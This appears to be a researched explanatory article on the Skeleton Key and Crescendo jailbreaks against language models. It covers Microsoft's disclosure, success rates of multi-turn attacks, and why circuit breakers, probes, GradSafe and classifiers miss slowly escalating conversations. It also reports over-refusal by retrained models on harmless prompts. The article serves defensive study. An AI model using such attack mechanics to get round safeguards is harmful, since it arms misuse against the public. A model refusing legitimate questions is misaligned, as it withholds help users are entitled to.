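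For Skeleton Key, Microsoft said only that it had told the affected companies "before publication". But the attack was already public by 26 June. Russinovich had briefly covered it in late May, under the name "Master Key", in a talk at Microsoft's developer conference, Build. (*MasterKey* (2023) describes an unrelated jailbreak tool.) By 7 June, *Inside AI Security with Mark Russinovich* (kurtsh, 2024) was recommending the talk as training. In the podcast, released on 19 June, Russinovich described the attack in enough detail for a listener to try it.

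The companies cannot have had long to prepare for the talk. Meta released Llama 3 on 18 April, so if Russinovich used the public release, Meta could have had at most about five weeks' notice before Build. OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May, so it could have had at most ten days. Microsoft may have alerted every company before the talk, but the June post does not establish this.

### The promises of 4 June

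The post of 4 June ended with four promises about how Microsoft would publish any jailbreak technique it discovered, and Skeleton Key was an early test of those promises.

| Promise | What the 26 June post provides |
|---|---|
| Describe the technique and how it works, with test results | A clear description, the affected models and the subjects tested, but no success rates |
| Follow responsible disclosure and give affected companies suitable time to act | A statement that Microsoft told them before publication, without dates |
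| Explain how Microsoft updated its own systems | Prompt Shields for models it manages on Azure, and unspecified "software updates" for Copilot and other products |
| Help others detect and mitigate the attack | Four layers of defense, advice on Azure tools, and a version of the attack in PyRIT for testing |

Microsoft kept the fourth promise best, although much of the advice concerns its own products. It partly kept the first and third. The second is the hardest to assess, because the companies needed time before the attack became public, which happened at Build.

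### Why there is no complete patch

In the podcast, Russinovich said that susceptibility to jailbreaks "can't be fixed" because it is inherent in how today's language models work. An ordinary software flaw is usually a mistake in a particular piece of code that programmers can patch, but a jailbreak doesn't depend on a single faulty line. Crescendo relies on a model's ability to build on earlier text, and Skeleton Key on its ability to accept new instructions. A chatbot needs both abilities to be useful.

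Fixes are also hard to verify. A model may respond differently each time it receives the same input, so one refusal does not prove that the attack has stopped working, and an attacker can phrase the same approach in many ways. If the model's weights are public, as Llama's are, the developer cannot update copies already downloaded. Russinovich said in the June episode that all the major models he had tested over Christmas were still susceptible to Crescendo, even though their developers knew about it.

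Defenses can still make jailbreaks take much longer to find. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing by the UK AI Security Institute, Davies (2025) reported that every leading model the institute had tested remained vulnerable, but that for some models the time needed to find a jailbreak had risen from ten minutes to seven hours in six months.

In its 4 June post, Microsoft advised developers to assume that any model could be jailbroken and to limit the damage. It would not give jailbreaks a severity rating of their own. A harmful answer shown to one user is a limited incident, while a jailbreak that triggers automated actions is more serious. This approach makes sense for a company securing an application, but it can understate the danger of a single answer that helps someone build a weapon.

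### Publishing the attacks and the tools

Delaying publication will not make an attack harmless if no patch is coming. Russinovich and colleagues argue that releasing Crescendomation helps developers test new models, find quick fixes and improve later safety training. This argument is stronger for Crescendomation than for a list of prompts, because no fixed list can fully test a model's resistance to an adaptive attack. The release has also proved useful. In 2025, *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* used the PyRIT version to show that Crescendo could beat a defense that had held up against single-turn attacks.

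The same program lets a less skilled attacker run many attempts with little effort, and there is demand for such help. SC Media cited a report by the security company Abnormal Security that jailbreak prompts were popular on criminal forums in April 2024. But Crescendo is simple enough to carry out by hand, and the researchers' manual attacks had succeeded where the program failed. Publishing the idea probably gave a determined attacker much of what they needed, and the program mainly added speed and scale.

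The problem is more serious for Skeleton Key because the same short request can unlock many subjects. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) simulates the release of a universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests. Safeguards slow attackers down until the release, after which they work as fast as they would with no safeguards. This assumption is pessimistic for Skeleton Key, since a company can filter a known request, but it shows why notice before release is valuable. Microsoft's June post nevertheless included a screenshot of an example attack, whereas *MasterKey* had withheld its exact prompts. Microsoft could have explained the mechanism and supplied test cases privately to the affected companies.

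Researchers who find a jailbreak now have several places to report it. Microsoft opened a bounty program for AI flaws in October 2023, and the podcast's host, Sherrod DeGrippo, invited listeners to submit jailbreaks to it. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks, most of which came from submissions to Anthropic's bounty program or from expert testers at the UK and US government AI institutes. A company's bounty program does not by itself alert competitors, but the UK institute works with most leading developers and can test the same weakness in several companies' models.

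A shared channel would be useful because different companies' models often have the same weakness. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) broke jailbreaks into their component techniques and found that some worked on many models, while others worked only on particular ones. It proposes a minimal standard for safeguards that would apply to every developer. This would give companies a common target, but someone who finds a jailbreak similar to Skeleton Key would still need a way to warn all of them before describing it publicly.

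## Tests of the explanation and the defenses, August 2024 to late 2026

By mid-2024, researchers had developed defenses that cut the success of automated jailbreaks to almost nothing, but had tested them mainly with single-turn attacks. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) asked experienced human testers to attack four of these defenses, all applied to Llama 3 8B. The testers worked on 240 HarmBench tasks through an ordinary chat window, with up to 30 minutes per attempt. Up to three people tried each task independently. A jailbreak counted as successful only if a human reviewer and a GPT-4o judge both accepted it.

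Against the three defenses with public code, the testers' success rate was 20 to 65 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined. The fourth defense was a commercial system called Cygnet, whose developers had reported a 0% success rate for automated attacks. The testers succeeded against it on 70.4% of tasks. Successful attacks took 13 to 17 minutes on average, and more than 90% of them used more than one turn.

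The comparison replaced a program with a person and a single message with a conversation, so some of the gap may come from human skill. Li and colleagues warned against comparing the two kinds of rate directly and suggested a future experiment that limits testers to one turn. They also left out Crescendo because its code was not yet public.

The testers also had some success against unlearning, which tries to remove hazardous knowledge from a model after training. The Crescendo paper had proposed a similar step before training, cleaning the data. The testers' success rate on biosecurity questions put to an "unlearned" model was 26 percentage points higher than the automated attacks' combined rate, so the model still had at least some of the knowledge.

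### Why circuit breakers miss Crescendo

One of the four defenses was circuit breakers. As a language model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers for every token at each of its layers. These internal states reflect what the text is about. Circuit breakers retrain the model so that its states for harmful text point in a different direction from the original model's. The training penalty is

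max(0, cos θ),

where θ is the angle between the old state and the new one, so the penalty reaches zero once the two are perpendicular. A second penalty keeps the states for harmless text as they were. If the retrained model starts to write something harmful, the change disrupts its processing and it may produce gibberish.

Circuit breakers had cut the success rate of unfamiliar single-turn attacks to an average of 3.8%. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft, including Russinovich and Salem, used PyRIT to run the multi-turn Crescendo attack about 20 times on each of ten tasks. Its average success rate was 64.2% against the original Llama 3 8B and 54.2% against the version with circuit breakers.

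That ten-point improvement was uneven across tasks. The attack's success rate fell from 55.6% to 7.1% for a firebomb manual and from 68.8% to 38.5% for a post promoting self-harm. On the other eight tasks it fell by an average of about five points, and on one of those it was higher with the defense than without it.

To find out why, Bullwinkel and colleagues studied five successful conversations they had conducted by hand. They kept the model's final answer identical and varied how many of the preceding turns the model received with it. They used probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal states, to measure how harmful the answer appeared in those states. They had trained the probes on thousands of harmful and harmless single-turn exchanges, and the probes correctly labeled more than 99% of tokens from new single-turn examples.

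As the model received more turns of the conversation, the probes tended to label a smaller share of the same answer's tokens harmful. The share usually fell sharply with the first added turn. It rose again when the team replaced the conversation with a direct request for the forbidden material.

This may explain how the attack works. No message in a Crescendo conversation expresses a harmful aim, so the model's internal states stay close to those in harmless exchanges, even while it writes the forbidden answer. Circuit breakers were trained to react to different states. The profanity experiment fits this explanation, since a request that named the word was enough to bring the refusal back.

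Another test bears on the Crescendo paper's suggestion that models give particular weight to text they generated themselves. The team pasted the whole conversation, including the model's replies, into a single user message. The probe results were nearly identical, and the attack generally still worked. The model therefore seems to have responded to the text's content, regardless of who wrote it. Pasting in a conversation is not a practical shortcut for an attacker, who would have to write the replies first. The result also weakens one argument for Microsoft's separate AI Watchdog, which is that it benefits from not having written the replies. If authorship makes no difference, the watchdog's protection would have to come mainly from its training on attacks.

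The content of the model's earlier replies did matter in some conversations. When the team prevented the model from using them, the final answer looked more harmful in those conversations. It changed much less in others, where most of the effect seems to have come from the user's messages.

These results all come from five conversations with one small model and its hardened version. The team acknowledges that the probes may have picked up some difference between single-turn and multi-turn text other than harmfulness. However, the finding that circuit breakers failed does not depend on the probes, and the separate result from human testers supports it.

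### How budgets and judges change the score

The measured success of a multi-turn attack can depend as much on the limits researchers set as on the attack itself, because a multi-turn attacker has many ways to keep trying. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested Crescendo and four other multi-turn attacks on the same 159 HarmBench tasks. Each attack first ran with the settings and judge from its original paper, allowing up to 50 exchanges with the target. All five then ran under common conditions: at most ten exchanges, three retries per turn, no fresh starts, and agreement among three judges before an attack counted as successful. The table gives the share of tasks on which each attack succeeded.

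| Attack | GPT-4o, original settings | GPT-4o, common conditions | GPT-5, original settings | GPT-5, common conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 67.3% | 24.1% | 18.3% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 59.8% | 56.6% | 25.2% |
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 44.7% | 81.1% | 11.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 19.5% | 35.2% | 10.7% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% | 17.6% | 71.1% | 7.6% |

Crescendo ranked fourth of five attacks against GPT-4o and last against GPT-5 under its original settings, but first and second, respectively, under common conditions. The other attacks' results fell for different reasons. Foot-in-the-Door depended on a lenient judge, and its success rate against GPT-4o fell to 17.6% when all three judges were used, even with its full budget of attempts. ActorBreaker depended more on its budget and lost more than half of its successes against GPT-4o when it had fewer attempts.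 Crescendo did about as well with the small budget as with the large one.

The lower figures may be too low, because the common conditions require three judges to agree. This rule removes many false successes, but it also discards any real success that even one judge misses.

Zhang and colleagues also swapped parts between attacks to see which mattered. Replacing Crescendo's method of writing the next message lowered its success substantially, while changing how it revised refused messages or decided when to retry had more moderate effects. This suggests that Crescendo's lead came more from its use of the conversation than from features such as backtracking, a question the 2024 comparison had left open.

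The fall from GPT-4o to GPT-5 is large under either set of conditions. The tests measured OpenAI's whole service, which may include classifiers and monitoring around the model, so they do not show that safety training alone caused the fall.

The choice of tasks can also change the result. *MultiBreak*, a 2026 benchmark with 10,389 multi-turn prompts, found that some categories of request that look harmless in a single turn elicit harmful answers much more effectively over several turns.

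### Whether more context helps a detector

Microsoft reported in 2024 that its existing detectors worked better against Crescendo when they received the whole conversation. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite with a different detector, GradSafe.

GradSafe adds a compliant opening such as "Sure" to a user's message and computes how the model's parameters would have to change to make that opening more likely. For harmful requests, these changes tend to point in a similar direction. The detector scores a new message by how closely the direction of its changes matches the average for known harmful requests. Sheta and colleagues applied it to conversations by scoring user messages one at a time, then several together, and keeping the highest score. They also tried scoring all the user's messages as one text.

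They measured performance with ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation. A perfect detector has a value of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Below 0.5, the detector tends to rate attacks as safer than harmless conversations.

Their first set of attacks was the 537 successful conversations that Li and colleagues had collected from human testers. When it read three user messages at a time, GradSafe scored 0.98 at distinguishing these attacks from 183 artificial chats about subjects such as cooking and travel, but 0.76 at distinguishing them from 2,000 real conversations of similar length. The difference was greater in practice, because a threshold that wrongly flagged 9% of the artificial chats flagged 91% of the real ones.

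Reading one message at a time worked best on the real conversations, with a value of 0.81. But a threshold that wrongly flagged one in ten harmless conversations caught only about half of the attacks. If one conversation in a thousand were an attack, that threshold would produce about 200 false alarms for every attack it caught.

Crescendo attacks were even harder to detect. Sheta and colleagues used PyRIT to run Crescendo on 200 HarmBench tasks against Llama 3.1 8B, and 149 runs succeeded. The other 51 crashed because the attacker's prompt grew too long, so the reported 74.5% success rate doesn't reliably measure the model's resistance. On the 149 successful conversations, GradSafe scored 0.50 with single messages, no better than guessing, and about 0.31 with three, meaning it rated most of these attacks as safer than ordinary conversations.

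The contents of the two sets of attacks help explain the difference between them. Only 109 of the 537 human conversations relied mainly on coaxing the model over several turns, the tactic closest to Crescendo. More used disguised text or direct requests, which leave something recognizable in a single message. In a Crescendo attack, the user's messages are polite and neutral, and the harmful text is in the model's replies, which GradSafe never received.

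That omission is one reason Microsoft's claim and this result can both be true. Microsoft's filter examined the whole conversation, while GradSafe received only more of the user's messages, and the harmless ones seem to have diluted any signal. The detectors also work differently, and the effect of context varies even for one method. When Sheta and colleagues used GradSafe with another model, Qwen2.5 7B, it did best when reading all the user's messages together, although the result was still poor at 0.59. Microsoft gave no figures for its claim, and these results do not confirm it.

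*Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) adds a theoretical reason to keep the earlier turns. It proves that no fixed window of recent prompts is enough in general. Two conversations can contain the same recent messages, yet answering may be harmless and useful in one and supply the last missing piece of something dangerous in the other, where the evidence lies just outside the window. A defender limited to the window has to treat both alike, so it either allows the harm or refuses the useful request.

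The proposed remedy is a running record, called a "watchman", that carries forward only what bears on safety. If the probability that the record wrongly marks a dangerous point as safe is at most δ per turn, the chance of failure over N turns is at most N × δ. An error rate of 1% per turn could therefore allow failure in up to 10% of ten-turn attacks. The proof shows that a detector can need information from earlier turns, but GradSafe's results show that including those turns in the input does not guarantee that the detector will use them well.

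### Training models to resist

La Malfa and colleagues also trained defenders through self-play, in which one copy of a model learns to attack while another learns to resist. The attackers split a harmful goal into pieces that each look innocent. Crescendo escalates instead, so it tested whether the defenders could also resist a different kind of attack. The researchers ran it on 260 harmful tasks per model, with up to ten rounds and ten backtracks. The table shows the results alongside the share of harmless prompts that each model refused in a separate test.

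| Model | Crescendo success, before and after training | Harmless prompts refused, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 73% → 61% | 0.0% → 5.5% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 28% → 27% | 1.9% → 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6.5% → 5.8% | 21.7% → 22.0% |

Only Gemma's improvement was statistically significant, and Crescendo still worked against it on most tasks. Training had cut the success rate of the split-up attacks on Qwen from 22.4% to 7.1% on AdvBench, but it had almost no effect on Crescendo, even though the model now refused more harmless prompts. Resistance to one multi-turn attack did not carry over to another, much as circuit breakers' resistance to single-turn attacks had not carried over to conversations. DeepSeek's low rates are weak evidence of good judgment, because the model already refused more than a fifth of harmless prompts.

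A particular risk of this kind of training is that the model learns to refuse too much. La Malfa and colleagues show that if the defender's reward depends only on preventing harm, refusing everything is an optimal strategy, so the training must also reward useful answers.

In *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models*, Kim and colleagues (2026) obtained a larger improvement with reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. They found that these models could recognize harmful requests almost perfectly but often fulfilled them anyway. They retrained the models on 1,000 examples in which the reasoning first restates the problem, then judges whether the request is harmful, and only then solves it or refuses.

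The test covered four small versions of DeepSeek's R1, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and ten tasks from the Crescendo paper. With one run for each combination of model and task, the attack succeeded in 21 of 40 runs (52.5%) before the training and 6 of 40 (15%) after it. With an earlier training method called STAR-1, the attack succeeded nine times, and never on the two smallest models. The drop from 21 to 6 is encouraging, but the sample is too small to rank the new method against others.

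The retrained models also refused an average of 19% of the questions in a test of harmless questions that sound dangerous, up from less than 1%. Using 3,000 training examples, In and colleagues cut this to 2.4% on two of the models, but their Crescendo results are for the 1,000-example version. In one conversation they describe, the retrained model stopped the attack by refusing a question about how people who self-harm might justify it to themselves. A psychology student could ask the same question, so a model that refuses it to stop attacks will also refuse some students.

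### Classifiers around deployed models

By early 2025, Anthropic had built on output filters, the only defense against multi-turn jailbreaks that Russinovich and Salem knew of. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two classifiers, one for inputs and one for outputs, trained on examples generated from written rules about what to allow. To estimate how the classifiers would affect ordinary use, Anthropic's researchers ran them on real users' questions about chemistry. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 3.6% of the questions by itself, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The researchers note that wrongful blocks were more noticeable in chemistry than elsewhere.

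Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares the earlier pair of classifiers with three newer systems built around an "exchange classifier", which evaluates the input and output together. In the version built for production, a simple probe of the model's internal states screens traffic first, and a second stage combines the probe with an exchange classifier. Of the four systems, this one was the most robust and used the least computation. The paper describes its refusal rates during the first week of real traffic as acceptable.

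The main measure of robustness was the number of serious vulnerabilities that human testers found per thousand queries. It helps a company estimate how much work an attacker must do, but it cannot be converted into a Crescendo success rate. Bullwinkel and colleagues' probes were almost perfect on single-turn examples but classified Crescendo answers as largely benign. These results suggest that a production probe used as the first stage needs training and testing on conversations that escalate slowly. An exchange classifier needs the same, because earlier turns can clarify an ambiguous answer or make a harmful one look ordinary.

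According to La Malfa and colleagues, OpenAI reports that it used self-play to train an attacker called GPT-Red, which it then used to train GPT-5.6. La Malfa and colleagues' own results were mixed, which is a good reason to test such a model against Crescendo separately. GPT-5's figure of 18.3% under common conditions may not hold for its successors.

AI companies usually publish safety results for new models in system cards, but the results are hard to compare. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, found that organizations use different threat models, attempt limits and judges. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, such choices changed one attack's success rate against GPT-4o from 86.8% to 17.6%. A multi-turn score in a system card therefore means little unless the company also states how many attempts the attacker had, whether the attacker could backtrack, and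 how the judge defined success.
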